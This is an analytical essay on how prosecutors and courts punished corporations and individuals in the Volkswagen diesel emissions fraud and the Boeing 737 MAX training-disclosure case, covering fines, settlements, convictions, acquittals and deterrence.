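Tallies such as Garrett's weight weak and strong cases equally, and the case against Volkswagen was unusually strong. Dozens of employees knew that the company was deceiving American regulators, some described the method in emails, and in 2017 the company pleaded guilty and promised to help prosecutors pursue its staff. If the state can ever punish individuals for lying to a regulator, it should be able to in this case. But more than eleven years after the fraud came to light, American courts have imprisoned two people, the longest German sentences are still under appeal, and no court has decided whether the former chief executive is guilty.

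### The defeat device

In 2006 Volkswagen badly wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, where limits on nitrogen oxides, a harmful part of diesel exhaust, were about to become much stricter. In its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors in engine development had realised they could not build a diesel engine that met the new limits and appealed to enough buyers. Engineers working for them wrote software to cheat the emissions test instead.

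Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the sequence and ran the emissions controls at full strength. On the road it cut them back, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. Such software is a defeat device, which the Clean Air Act prohibits, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Engineers at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, built a different version for a larger engine. It used less exhaust-cleaning fluid in normal driving, so the cars could have a smaller fluid tank and more room for luggage.

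Carmakers need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new car in the United States, so Volkswagen had to repeat the lie in its application for every model year. With each application, a company representative signed a statement that the emissions controls posed no unreasonable risk to health, "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief". This was a weak officer certification because it covered what the company believed rather than what the signer knew.

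Some engineers objected early. In May 2006 one warned colleagues by email that a software function borrowed from Audi was pure cheating and that they absolutely could not use it in the American project. That autumn, junior engineers took their objections to the supervisor of engine development for the Volkswagen brand, who told them to carry on and, in effect, not to get caught. So at least one senior manager had thought about the risk of detection, but he tried to reduce it rather than drop the plan.

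In 2012 parts of the exhaust system began to fail, and engineers suspected that cars were staying in test mode on the road. They explained this to two supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document illustrating the software. The engineers then made the software better at recognising a test by having it check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. Volkswagen added this feature to cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement. By 2015 it had sold about 585,000 cars with defeat devices in the United States.

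### What staff told regulators in 2014 and 2015

In March 2014 some Volkswagen employees learned that researchers at West Virginia University had measured the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. Two were Volkswagens, and they emitted up to about 40 times the limit that applied in the laboratory. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), working with the EPA, began asking Volkswagen why.

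Volkswagen engineers formed a task force to prepare answers for the regulators. Their supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014 employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the difference. For more than a year, the company offered the regulators repairs and explanations that left out the real cause.

Audi's staff did the same for the larger engine. In January 2015 CARB refused to approve the 2016 models until Audi confirmed that the cars did not have the same problem. Audi employees gave that assurance on 24 March while concealing a defeat device, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

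By the summer the regulators were threatening to withhold approval for Volkswagen's smaller 2016 diesels as well. On 18 August 2015 supervisors approved a script for continuing the deception at a meeting with CARB the next day. At the meeting, an employee ignored his instructions and revealed that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. On 3 September a supervisor formally admitted that Volkswagen had used a defeat device, but falsely implied that he had not known about it before.

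The EPA announced the violation on 18 September. In November it accused the company of cheating with the larger engine too. Volkswagen publicly denied this, but Audi admitted it to the EPA 17 days later.

Just before the admission in September, an in-house lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check what they had. Several took this to mean they should delete documents. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands, many of which the company later recovered. Volkswagen admitted that the employees did this to protect the company and themselves from legal consequences.

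The evidence about the threat to the company is similar. In April 2014 the task force gave a supervisor a presentation on what discovery could cost Volkswagen, including substantial fines for each car. The company kept lying for another 16 months. But by April 2014 the cars were already on the road, so admitting the truth would have made the penalty certain, while concealment offered a chance of escaping it. The continued lying therefore doesn't mean that fines fail to deter.

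If confessing would cost a company $20 billion and being caught after further lies would cost $25 billion, lying is cheaper on average as long as the chance of being caught is below 80%. Doubling both figures leaves that threshold unchanged, so raising both in proportion doesn't make confession more attractive. Arlen and Kraakman propose a bigger discount for confessing, which would lower the threshold. A manager who faces prison whether he confesses or gets caught has a similar reason to stay silent.

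### What the company paid

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. The conspiracy charge included wire fraud because Volkswagen had deceived the customers who bought its cars as well as the EPA.

The plea agreement shows how prosecutors arrived at the criminal fine:

1. They started with the financial loss from the offence, about $17.1 billion, and halved it to reflect the risk that each side would run in a contested hearing.
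2. They multiplied the result by between two and four, because of factors such as the company's size and the destruction of documents. This gave a range of $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion.
3. They took about 20% off the bottom of the range for cooperation.
4. They deducted $11 billion for what Volkswagen had already agreed to pay to customers and an environmental fund.

The fine was $2.8 billion. Another $1.5 billion in civil penalties brought the total to $4.3 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Volkswagen had also settled claims over the cars with the smaller engine for $14.7 billion and over those with the larger one for $1 billion.

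Volkswagen received a discount of about $3.4 billion for cooperating, although it had not reported its own misconduct. In return, it gave prosecutors evidence from several countries, interviews with hundreds of witnesses and facts about the people involved. It also dismissed six employees, suspended eight and disciplined three others. It had to accept an outside monitor for up to three years, and the monitor chosen was Larry Thompson, who wrote the 2003 memo on charging individuals.

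In June 2018 the German authorities fined Volkswagen €1 billion, TRT World reports. The fine was administrative because German criminal law does not apply to companies.

The fraud had cost the Volkswagen group about €32.2 billion by the end of 2020, according to the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil II ZR 154/23* (2025), a ruling by Germany's highest civil court. The $4.3 billion in American penalties and the €1 billion German fine make up roughly 15% of that. Much of the rest went on compensation, refits and legal costs. A company deciding whether to cheat would have to count all of these, not just the penalties. But the largest costs arose because Volkswagen had millions of customers who could sue or demand repairs. A company may face little beyond the fine if the people harmed by its lie can't trace the harm back to it.

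### The engineers and managers

The Justice Department announced charges against six employees in January 2017, on the same day as the company's plea deal. Sally Yates, who had issued a memo on individual accountability 16 months earlier, said that investigators had followed the evidence "from the showroom to the boardroom". None of the six sat on the main management board of Volkswagen AG, though one was on the separate board that ran the Volkswagen brand.

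Only one of the six, Oliver Schmidt, was in American custody. Police had arrested him in Miami four days earlier, while he was visiting the United States. The others were believed to be in Germany, which does not usually extradite its citizens to face American courts. By May 2018 prosecutors had announced charges against nine people in all and convicted two, Schmidt and an engineer named James Liang. Volkswagen had given prosecutors facts about the people involved, as the Yates memo required, but the department still could not bring most of those it had charged to court.

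The table gives the main convictions.

| Person | Position | Offence | Sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Engineer | Conspiracy (US) | 40 months in prison | Pleaded guilty |
| Oliver Schmidt | Head of Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan | Conspiracy (US) | 84 months in prison | Pleaded guilty |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi | Fraud by negligence (Germany) | 21 months, suspended, and €1.1 million | Final |
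| Jens H. | Head of diesel engine development | Fraud (Germany) | 54 months in prison | Under appeal |
| Hanno J. | Head of drive electronics | Fraud (Germany) | 31 months in prison | Under appeal |
| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Head of development for the Volkswagen brand | Fraud (Germany) | 15 months, suspended | Under appeal |
| Fourth manager | Volkswagen manager | Fraud (Germany) | 22 months, suspended | Under appeal |

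Liang and Schmidt pleaded guilty, so neither put a defence to a jury. Schmidt had run the office that submitted applications to the EPA and CARB. In 2015 he moved back to headquarters, where he worked on emissions problems. That August he met a CARB official and did not disclose the software.

Stadler, who led Audi from 2007 to 2018 and joined Volkswagen's main board in 2010, is the most senior person convicted so far. He admitted what Fortune's *Ex-Volkswagen CEO to finally face trial nine years after ‘dieselgate’ scandal* (2024) describes as fraud by negligence, in a deal that gave him a suspended sentence. He also had to pay €1.1 million, between a fifth and a third of his annual pay in the years just after the scandal broke. The judgment is now final, according to the Swiss financial news site cash.ch.

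A court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted the other four in May 2025 after a trial of nearly four years. The positions and sentences in the table come from Fortune's *4 former Volkswagen managers convicted in ‘dieselgate’ emissions-cheating scandal* (2025), which follows the German custom of withholding some surnames. An Associated Press report gives the fourth manager's sentence as 10 months, not 22. All four have appealed and regard themselves as scapegoats. Ferdinand Dudenhöffer, a German car industry analyst, also used that word when the verdict came out.

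The sentences lend some support to that complaint. Neusser was responsible for developing every Volkswagen-brand car, and Schmidt worked directly for him while the company was misleading CARB. American prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy, wire fraud and breaking the Clean Air Act. Schmidt was arrested in the United States and sentenced to seven years in prison. Neusser's case went to a German court, which gave him a suspended sentence of 15 months that is not yet final. The difference seems to depend more on where each man was sentenced than on how much power he had. Of the five people in the table whom German courts convicted, the two most senior also avoided prison.

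But rank isn't the only possible explanation. The managers with the longest sentences in Germany ran departments close to the engine and its electronics, and probably knew more about the software. Neusser took over engine development in 2011, five years after the project began. Unlike the other four, Stadler also made a deal. These cases fit Buell's observation that people who work closely with a product tend to have the guilty knowledge. The cases can't show whether courts were lenient towards senior people or whether the senior people had done less.

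Volkswagen's plea agreement left the same question open. It describes the conduct of "supervisors", which it defines as senior employees below the main management board. The company insisted for years that no member of that board had taken part. American prosecutors then charged the board's former chairman, which contradicted the company's position, as Ewing (2018) pointed out in *Ex-Volkswagen C.E.O. Charged With Fraud Over Diesel Emissions*.

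### Martin Winterkorn

Martin Winterkorn ran Volkswagen from January 2007 until he resigned in September 2015, days after the EPA's announcement. He earned about €15 million a year from 2012 to 2014. He denies all criminal responsibility and says he learned of the cheating only shortly before it became public. No court has convicted him, and the law presumes him innocent.

The American indictment became public in May 2018. It charges Volkswagen's former chief executive with one count of conspiracy and three of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CEO of Volkswagen AG Charged with Conspiracy and Wire Fraud*. Prosecutors rely on two events to show what he knew.

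The first is a one-page memo of 22 May 2014 by Bernd Gottweis, a manager responsible for product safety. He described the West Virginia results and warned that Volkswagen had no well-founded explanation for them, and that the authorities would probably investigate whether the cars contained software that recognised a test. Another senior executive attached the memo to a note addressed to Winterkorn.

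The other is a meeting at headquarters on 27 July 2015, which staff called the "damage table meeting". Prosecutors allege that employees used slides to explain to Winterkorn how Volkswagen was deceiving the regulators, what it had not yet disclosed and what could happen if it were caught. He allegedly approved a plan that included sending Schmidt to meet CARB without revealing the software, rather than ordering employees to tell the truth.

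The meeting would be much stronger evidence than the memo. Addressing a memo to the chief executive doesn't prove that he read it, and by the department's account it warned of what the authorities might look for without quite telling him that the software existed. If witnesses confirmed what he heard and approved in July 2015, he would find it much harder to deny that he knew. But the meeting took place less than two months before the EPA's announcement, so it could not prove that he knew during most of the cover-up, let alone when the company designed the software.

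American prosecutors have not been able to try Winterkorn because he stayed in Germany. In April 2019 prosecutors in Braunschweig brought their own charges of serious fraud, breach of trust and breaking competition law. They alleged that he learned of the manipulation on 25 May 2014 and failed to act, although as chief executive he had a special duty to inform the authorities and customers and to stop the company from installing more of the software. They said that his silence had also made the company's fines much higher. The maximum sentence for serious fraud is ten years.

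American prosecutors allege that Volkswagen's former chief executive agreed to continue a deception, while German prosecutors charge him over what he failed to do. The German prosecutors therefore do not have to prove that he ordered anyone to lie, but they must still prove when he knew of the deception. The responsible corporate officer doctrine, which American courts applied to Dotterweich and Park, does not require proof of knowledge.

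Prosecutors have given different dates for when Winterkorn learned of the defeat devices. In June 2021, Berlin prosecutors charged him with giving false testimony to a parliamentary committee in 2017, when he said he had learned of the devices only in September 2015. They alleged that he had known since May 2015, a year later than the date in the Braunschweig charges, TRT World reports. The two dates are compatible, since the Berlin prosecutors needed to show only that he knew before September. But the difference matters to the fraud case, because if a court accepted only the later date, the period in which he allegedly failed to act would shrink from about 16 months to four. He also faces a charge of market manipulation for allegedly failing to inform investors in time.

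Winterkorn was due to stand trial in 2021 alongside the four managers who were later convicted, but the court separated his case because of his health. His trial opened in September 2024, when he was 77, with 89 hearings planned. It stopped after a few days because he had an accident. In July 2025 the court provisionally terminated the proceedings, according to The Independent's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn*. An expert will continue to review his health, and the trial can resume if he recovers.

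### Who paid the €288 million

Volkswagen made its own claims against former executives. In March 2021 it concluded that Winterkorn had breached his duty of care by failing to find out promptly and fully why some American diesels contained illegal software. This is much easier to prove than fraud, because it doesn't require showing that he knew the company was lying. Three months later Volkswagen settled with him and three others for about €288 million.

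| Who agreed to pay | Amount |
|---|---|
| Directors' and officers' insurers | €270 million |
| Martin Winterkorn | €11.2 million |
| Rupert Stadler | €4.1 million |
| Wolfgang Hatz, formerly on Porsche's board | €1.5 million |
| Stefan Knirsch, formerly on Audi's board | €1 million |

Insurers covered about 94% of the total. Winterkorn's share was roughly nine months of his former pay, and he was to settle part of it by giving up claims he had against the companies. Stadler was to settle his whole share that way. Volkswagen also promised, under certain conditions, to protect both men from claims by others over the scandal.

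The settlement covered less than 1% of what the fraud had cost by then, and larger personal payments would not have covered much more. Even if Winterkorn had earned €15 million in each of his nearly nine years in charge, his total pay would have been about €130 million, or 0.4% of the loss. Polinsky and Shavell's point that employees can't pay for the harm they do holds even for one of the best-paid managers in Germany.

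American prosecutors had been stricter about the company's fine. The plea agreement bars Volkswagen from claiming the fine against tax or seeking reimbursement for it from anyone, including an insurer. A similar ban on insurance for executives would have made the settlement hurt them more, but would probably also have made the sum far smaller, since none of them could have replaced the insurers' €270 million. Insurance served the settlement's purpose, which was compensation rather than punishment, but it is a mistake to count the €288 million as a penalty that executives paid.

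Shareholders approved the settlement in July 2021 with more than 99% of the vote. Three large investors held about 90% of the votes, but according to the appeal court the smaller shareholders who voted were almost as unanimous. One hope behind fining a company is that its owners will then discipline the managers. Volkswagen's owners had lost tens of billions, yet they accepted a small recovery and promised not to sue other current and former board members. This may have been sensible, because the alternative was years of public litigation with an uncertain result.

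A few shareholders objected, and in September 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof partly agreed with them. It annulled the approval of the insurers' payment because the company had not stated in the meeting agenda that the deal would also free most other executives from liability, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. The court sent the approval of the deals with Winterkorn and Stadler back to a lower court in Celle, according to the law firm Oppenhoff (2025). Shareholders had not been allowed to ask how much money the two men had, and without knowing that they could hardly judge whether €11.2 million was a fair sum.

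In June 2026, Volkswagen put a new deal with the insurers, now worth about €278 million, to its shareholders. It again included promises not to sue current and former members of both boards, according to the resolution published by Brewin Dolphin. The meeting also confirmed the earlier settlement with Winterkorn. *VW-Vergleich vor Gericht* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that a shareholders' association has challenged both decisions in court, arguing that investors still lacked information about Winterkorn's wealth and about who benefits. The settlement with the insurers is therefore still not secure, five years after Volkswagen announced it.

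### Trials until 2028

The last large trial opened in Braunschweig on 24 November 2026. Prosecutors say the six defendants, who held senior positions at Volkswagen, knew about the illegal software and failed in their duty to stop the company from making and selling cars with it. The charges cover November 2006 to September 2015 and, according to cash.ch, more than nine million vehicles. Lawyers for two defendants told the court they expected acquittals. They also criticized the delay, since prosecutors had filed the charges in 2021.

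*Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, shows how slow the process remains. The court has set more than 150 dates, two a week, up to December 2028. Four trials are now running in parallel in Braunschweig, and appeals are likely whatever the verdicts. Evidence from the earlier hearings has also led to more than 30 new cases against people suspected of false testimony, according to the same report.

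The case against the company moved much faster. Volkswagen pleaded guilty 18 months after the EPA's announcement and paid the German fine within three years. A company can settle because it wants certainty and can spread the cost. A person who faces prison has more reason to fight, and when many people took part, each is entitled to a separate judgment on what they knew. The individual cases that ended soonest in each country also ended in a plea or a deal. Resolving a case quickly therefore often means treating the defendant leniently, as with Stadler, though not with Schmidt.

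Delay weakens the threat of prison because people generally care less about a penalty the further away it is. In the earlier example, convicting the manager with the $1 million bonus in just over half of discovered cases would deter him. If he discounts the future by 5% a year and his sentence comes ten years after the lie, prosecutors would have to convict in about 81% of those cases. If it comes after 15 years, even certain conviction would not deter him. Jens H. and his colleagues heard their verdicts more than 18 years after engineers first objected to the software.

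Delay also reduces the chance of any conviction, because witnesses forget and defendants fall ill. This protects senior people most, since they tend to be older. Winterkorn was about 66 when Gottweis wrote his memo and 78 when the court halted the trial. Illness can't halt a case against a company in this way. Delay also harms innocent defendants, who spend years under suspicion before a court clears them.

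### Measuring what the penalties deterred

The fines and prison sentences came after the original fraud, so they could not have prevented it. Deterrence would have depended on the punishment that Volkswagen's staff expected in 2006, which the court records don't show. Carmakers had paid penalties for cheating on emissions before. The $7 million that Ford paid after its engineers tampered with certification tests evidently didn't stop Volkswagen. It may have stopped other carmakers, but nobody can count those that considered a defeat device and decided against it.

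A first step would be to compare the fine with Volkswagen's profit from cheating, but the plea agreement gives the loss to others instead. That loss was about $29,000 for each American car, which must be far more than Volkswagen made on one, so it can't be used to estimate the profit.

Even if Volkswagen and its competitors became more honest after 2015, the timing would not show whether fines or prison sentences were responsible, because the company was paying record penalties while Liang and Schmidt were going to prison. Road testing is also a simpler explanation for any improvement. Volkswagen's settlement with the EPA required it to start testing its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the fraud. Software that recognises a laboratory test is of little use to a carmaker whose cars are also measured in traffic, whether or not its managers fear prison.

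## Boeing: the acquitted pilot and the company's settlements

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat, while the deception Boeing admitted was a failure to correct the record. Two of its pilots discovered that a piece of flight software could do more than they had told the regulator, and they didn't report it. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him in less than two hours. Boeing signed two settlements and offered to plead guilty in between, but no court convicted it.

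### What the training officials didn't know

Most public information about the deception comes from the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, which Boeing signed in January 2021. Boeing accepted this account in exchange for deferred prosecution, and the two pilots had no say in it.

Boeing started developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a rival's new fuel-efficient jet. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they made its nose pitch up during a tight corkscrew turn at high speed. Airline pilots would not normally fly this turn, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have refused to approve an aircraft that handled badly in it. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down, to solve the problem.

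MCAS could originally activate only in that turn, at about 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. Boeing later lowered the minimum to about 20%, so the software could also push the nose down at take-off and landing speeds.

The FAA had two groups working on the MAX, with separate staff and managers. One decided whether the aircraft was airworthy. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. Boeing told the airworthiness group, but not the training group, about the wider range.

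The group's choice among five training levels, A to E, was worth a lot of money to Boeing. A pilot could finish Level B in a few hours on a tablet, but Level D required time in a full-flight simulator, which costs millions of dollars and keeps pilots off paying flights. An airline that already flew 737s had much less reason to switch to the rival's jet if its pilots needed only Level B training to fly the MAX. Boeing estimated that avoiding simulator training saved it $243.6 million. Simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, according to Koenig's Associated Press report, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*.

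Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, led the team that dealt with the training group. In a 2014 email he predicted that if the company lost Level B, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders". In another, he wrote that one of the programme's directives was not to create any differences from the older 737. He was in much the same position as Coffee's middle manager with a target to meet.

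In June 2015 Forkner and colleagues told the training group that MCAS could activate only in the high-speed turn. The group gave the MAX a provisional Level B in August 2016, assuming that no important system would change. On 15 November, MCAS came on at low speed while Forkner was flying a simulator. He messaged a colleague that the software was "running rampant" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them.

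Neither man told the training group. A week later Forkner proposed deleting MCAS from its draft report, saying the software worked only outside normal flight. In January 2017 he sent a reminder, "Delete MCAS", which the U.S. Department of Justice later quoted in its charge against the company. The final report, published that July, required Level B training and didn't mention MCAS, so pilots' manuals and training materials left it out too.

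A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. WTOP reports that in both crashes, faulty readings from a single sensor caused the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

The lie about training was only part of what went wrong. Someone also chose to let MCAS, a powerful piece of software, depend on one sensor, and the criminal charge didn't cover that choice. The training group learned about MCAS's wider range after the first crash and was still reviewing the software when the second plane crashed. Even so, federal judge Reed O'Connor found in 2022 that the people on both flights were legally crime victims because Boeing's conspiracy had directly harmed them.

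### The first settlement

On 7 January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a DPA, which put the charge on hold, the same day. Levin (2021), in *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle 737 Max fraud charge*, reported the headline sum, but less than a tenth of it was a fine:

- $243.6 million as a criminal fine
- $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, whose MAX fleets had been grounded
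- $500 million for the families of the people who died

Boeing could count payments it had already made to the airlines towards the $1.77 billion, so it owed less than that in new money.

Boeing's $243.6 million fine equaled the amount it had saved. Prosecutors started from that amount, set a range of one to two times it, and chose the minimum. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the basic model calls for a fine ten times as large, or about $2.4 billion.

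The whole $2.5 billion would just reach that figure. But Boeing owed most of it because two planes crashed, and a company deciding whether to mislead a training official is unlikely to plan for a crash. The $243.6 million also leaves out any sales Boeing would have lost to its rival if the MAX had needed simulator training.

Prosecutors could have based Boeing's fine on a much larger figure, the airlines' $1.77 billion loss. They used the company's own savings instead, although they had based Volkswagen's fine on the loss to other people. With the same multipliers, the airlines' loss would have produced a range of $1.77 billion to $3.54 billion.

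Boeing got only partial credit for cooperating because its response frustrated the investigation for the first six months, though it eventually handed over what it knew about the individuals involved. The Department did not require an outside monitor. It gave several reasons, including that the misconduct was neither widespread nor "facilitated by senior management", and that other Boeing staff had told the FAA's airworthiness group about MCAS.

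The victims' families never accepted this version. In 2024 some of them filed a *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts*, which calls the agreed account a "limited recitation" and adds to it. Boeing and the Department both had reasons to keep the agreed account narrow. Boeing could more easily admit to a lie by two pilots than to one that involved its leadership, and a short list of facts left the Department with less to prove if the deal broke down.

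### The case against Mark Forkner

A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021, after he had left Boeing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, he faced two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts, each carrying up to 10 years in prison, and four counts of wire fraud, each carrying up to 20. Kenneth Polite, who then ran the Criminal Division, presented the indictment as a warning to anyone thinking of obstructing a regulator.

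FlightGlobal reports that the court dismissed the aircraft-parts counts in February 2022, before the trial, leaving the four counts of wire fraud.

Wire fraud requires a victim with money or property at stake, so prosecutors named the airlines as the victims rather than the FAA. They alleged that Forkner hid the change from the FAA, that the airlines received documents that omitted MCAS, and that they paid Boeing tens of millions of dollars without knowing about the change.

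The testimony at Forkner's trial took less than three days. Prosecutors relied heavily on his messages, especially the one in which he said he had lied unknowingly. His lawyers told the jury that Boeing's engineers hadn't informed him of the change to MCAS, and that Boeing and FAA officials were using him as a scapegoat. He didn't testify, and the only defence witness was a current Boeing pilot, who spoke for about an hour. On 23 March 2022 the jury found Forkner not guilty on all four counts.

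The message that looked worst for Forkner also helped him, because it said he had misled the FAA "unknowingly", which would make his 2015 briefing an honest mistake. Prosecutors had to show that he later decided to deceive the FAA and was doing so when he emailed to ask it to delete mention of MCAS. That was harder to prove because the email repeated what both sides had already agreed.

According to Boeing's statement of facts, he asked a senior engineer about MCAS around the time of the simulator flight, and the engineer confirmed that it could activate outside the high-speed turn. So even if nobody told him about the change when Boeing made it, he had apparently learned of it before he sent the emails. But the engineer referred him to other specialists for the details, so he may never have fully understood how much had changed.

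Prosecutors probably failed to prove intent. Godlewski reports in *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case* that the jury found too little evidence that Forkner meant to deceive anyone. One juror suggested that it was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication". Juries don't publish their reasons, and one juror may not speak for the other 11. The jury could also have doubted the link between Forkner's silence and the airlines' money. But the juror's remark fits the facts well, because one part of Boeing had told one part of the FAA about the change, and neither made sure that the people working on training knew.

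Prosecutors charged nobody else at Boeing. They didn't charge the colleague who received Forkner's messages, even though the statement of facts contains a more direct accusation against him. After the Lion Air crash, according to that statement, he told an FAA official that he hadn't known about the wider range, and he caused Boeing to give the agency a misleading presentation. He has never had the chance to answer this at a trial. Boeing's settlements don't protect any individual from prosecution, but charges now look unlikely because the company's agreement to extend the legal time limit for charging it doesn't cover its employees.

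### How a company can confess to what a jury won't find

Boeing agreed in 2021 that the facts of its case proved the conspiracy charge "beyond a reasonable doubt". Fourteen months later, a jury acquitted the pilot at the centre of those facts. The two outcomes are legally compatible, partly because Boeing and the pilot faced different charges.

Boeing was charged with conspiracy to defraud the United States, which doesn't require a financial loss. Forkner was charged with wire fraud, so the jury never had to decide whether he had conspired against the FAA. Prosecutors might have done better with the conspiracy charge, since they could have left the airlines out of the case. But they would have had to prove an agreement to deceive, and the only other person in the alleged conspiracy was the colleague who had written that it wasn't a lie. They would also still have had to prove that Forkner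 meant to deceive. If the juror's remark reflects the jury's view, a conspiracy charge would probably have failed too.

Prosecutors also had to prove their case against Forkner at trial, which they did not have to do with Boeing. Forkner's lawyers could cross-examine witnesses and needed only to raise a reasonable doubt. A juror who thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should still acquit. Nobody cross-examined witnesses about Boeing's confession. The company promised not to contradict it, but the promise did not bind employees defending themselves, so Forkner could dispute the whole account.

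Boeing and the pilot also had different incentives. Suppose a company believes it has a 70% chance of winning at trial, but a conviction would cost it $2 billion in fines and lost government contracts. The expected cost of going to trial is $600 million, so it makes sense to settle for $244 million even though the company would probably have won. Suppose an employee has the same 70% chance of acquittal and would get five years if convicted. His expected sentence is a year and a half, so he does better to go to trial than to accept two years for a guilty plea. He may reject a shorter sentence too if a felony conviction would end his career.

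The people who sign a settlement for a company aren't the ones who would go to prison. Boeing's directors approved a deal that used the company's money and blamed two pilots who no longer mattered much to it.

A company's settlement is therefore weak evidence of whether prosecutors could convict its staff. Judge Rakoff asked why prosecutors who can prove an employee's crime don't charge anyone. In Boeing's case they charged a pilot but couldn't prove their case. Garrett found that prosecutors charge individuals alongside only about a third of settlements. This may partly reflect similarly weak cases, since prosecutors can usually tell when a jury is unlikely to convict.

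A less comfortable possibility for the Department is that neither pilot meant to deceive the FAA. A company's guilty knowledge has to come from its employees, and according to the settlement Boeing's came from those two pilots. If they were honest, Boeing may have confessed to a crime that, as prosecutors described it, it didn't commit. The engineers knew about the change, and the pilots dealt with the training group. If nobody who had both pieces of information intended to mislead, the knowledge was scattered among employees in a way that American law handles badly. The jury's verdict doesn't establish that the pilots were honest, only that prosecutors failed to prove intent, and the settlement leaves the question open for good.

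The acquittal also weakened the warning that Polite had sent. Forkner still spent five months facing decades in prison, which might frighten another technical pilot into correcting the record, or equally into no longer writing candid messages. An executive would have less to fear, since prosecutors charged no one more senior than the chief technical pilot and failed to convict him.

### The door plug and the broken agreement

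Boeing's DPA was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) told the court in a letter that Boeing had broken the agreement.

The U.S. Department of Justice found that Boeing had failed to build the anti-fraud programme it had promised, but did not accuse the company of another lie. The Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) gives its reasons, which Boeing did not adopt.

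Before delivering a MAX to an American airline, Boeing must certify to the FAA that the aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The employee who signs relies on the factory's records. In its own assessments from 2021 to 2023, Boeing identified a risk that doing assembly steps out of order could lead it to deliver a plane that wasn't airworthy. According to the Department, senior executives prioritized keeping planes moving through the factory over fixing this. The compliance staff took no part in the assessments, so nobody considered whether the certificates might be false.

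As with certified accounts, an employee who trusts bad records can sign a false certificate without committing a crime. A penalty on the company can at least give it a reason to improve the records. The first settlement apparently did not give Boeing enough reason to do so, though the Department accepted that the company had taken "considerable steps" in other areas.

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original conspiracy charge, which the Department of Justice called the most serious offence it could readily prove. Under the deal, Boeing would have paid another $243.6 million fine and accepted an independent monitor, according to JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024). O'Connor, who had also presided over Forkner's trial, rejected the plea that December. His concerns included the arrangements for the monitor, according to FlightGlobal.

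After rejecting Boeing's plea agreement, the judge ordered a trial. But in May 2025 the Justice Department signed a non-prosecution agreement under which it would drop the charge, so Boeing would avoid the conviction that the plea would have brought.

| | DPA, January 2021 | Plea deal, July 2024 (rejected) | NPA, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New criminal fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
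| Required spending on compliance and safety | No set sum | At least $455 million | At least $455 million |
| Outside supervision | None | Independent monitor | Compliance consultant |
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |

The NPA also required Boeing to provide $444.5 million for the families and to have its board meet with them. News reports valued the agreement at $1.1 billion in total, and the fine was about a fifth of that. Boeing could count money it had spent on compliance since July 2024, so some of the compliance spending may not have been new.

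The two fines total $487.2 million, twice what Boeing saved. The Department described this total as the legal maximum, so by its calculation a trial could not have produced a larger fine. In the basic model, a fine of twice the gain deters only a company that expects to be caught more than half the time.

A trial could have led to a conviction and a period of court supervision, and a jury would have heard Boeing's account for the first time. Instead, the Department found that Boeing had broken its promises and then agreed to a second settlement that left no charge pending. The settlement cost Boeing another $688 million in fines and compensation, but the sequence of events may matter more to other companies than the money. A company that signs a DPA today has less reason to believe that a breach will end in a conviction.

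### Whether to hold a trial

The Department argued for dropping the charge mainly because it might lose at trial. If a jury acquitted Boeing, the company would escape any further punishment, whereas the NPA guaranteed the fine, the compensation and the safety spending. The worry had some basis, since a jury had already acquitted Forkner.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes O'Connor's order calling the claim about litigation risk "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. His argument is the stronger one. Forkner's jury had no signed confession from him, whereas the DPA would have let prosecutors use Boeing's at trial and barred the company from disputing it. Some risk remained because jurors can refuse to convict for any reason, but it was much smaller than the risk the Department took in prosecuting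 Forkner.

Boeing's lawyer, Paul Clement, told the appeal court that the company deeply regretted the crashes, had taken "extraordinary steps" to improve and had paid the families substantial compensation. He said more than 60 families supported the deal and dozens more didn't oppose it.

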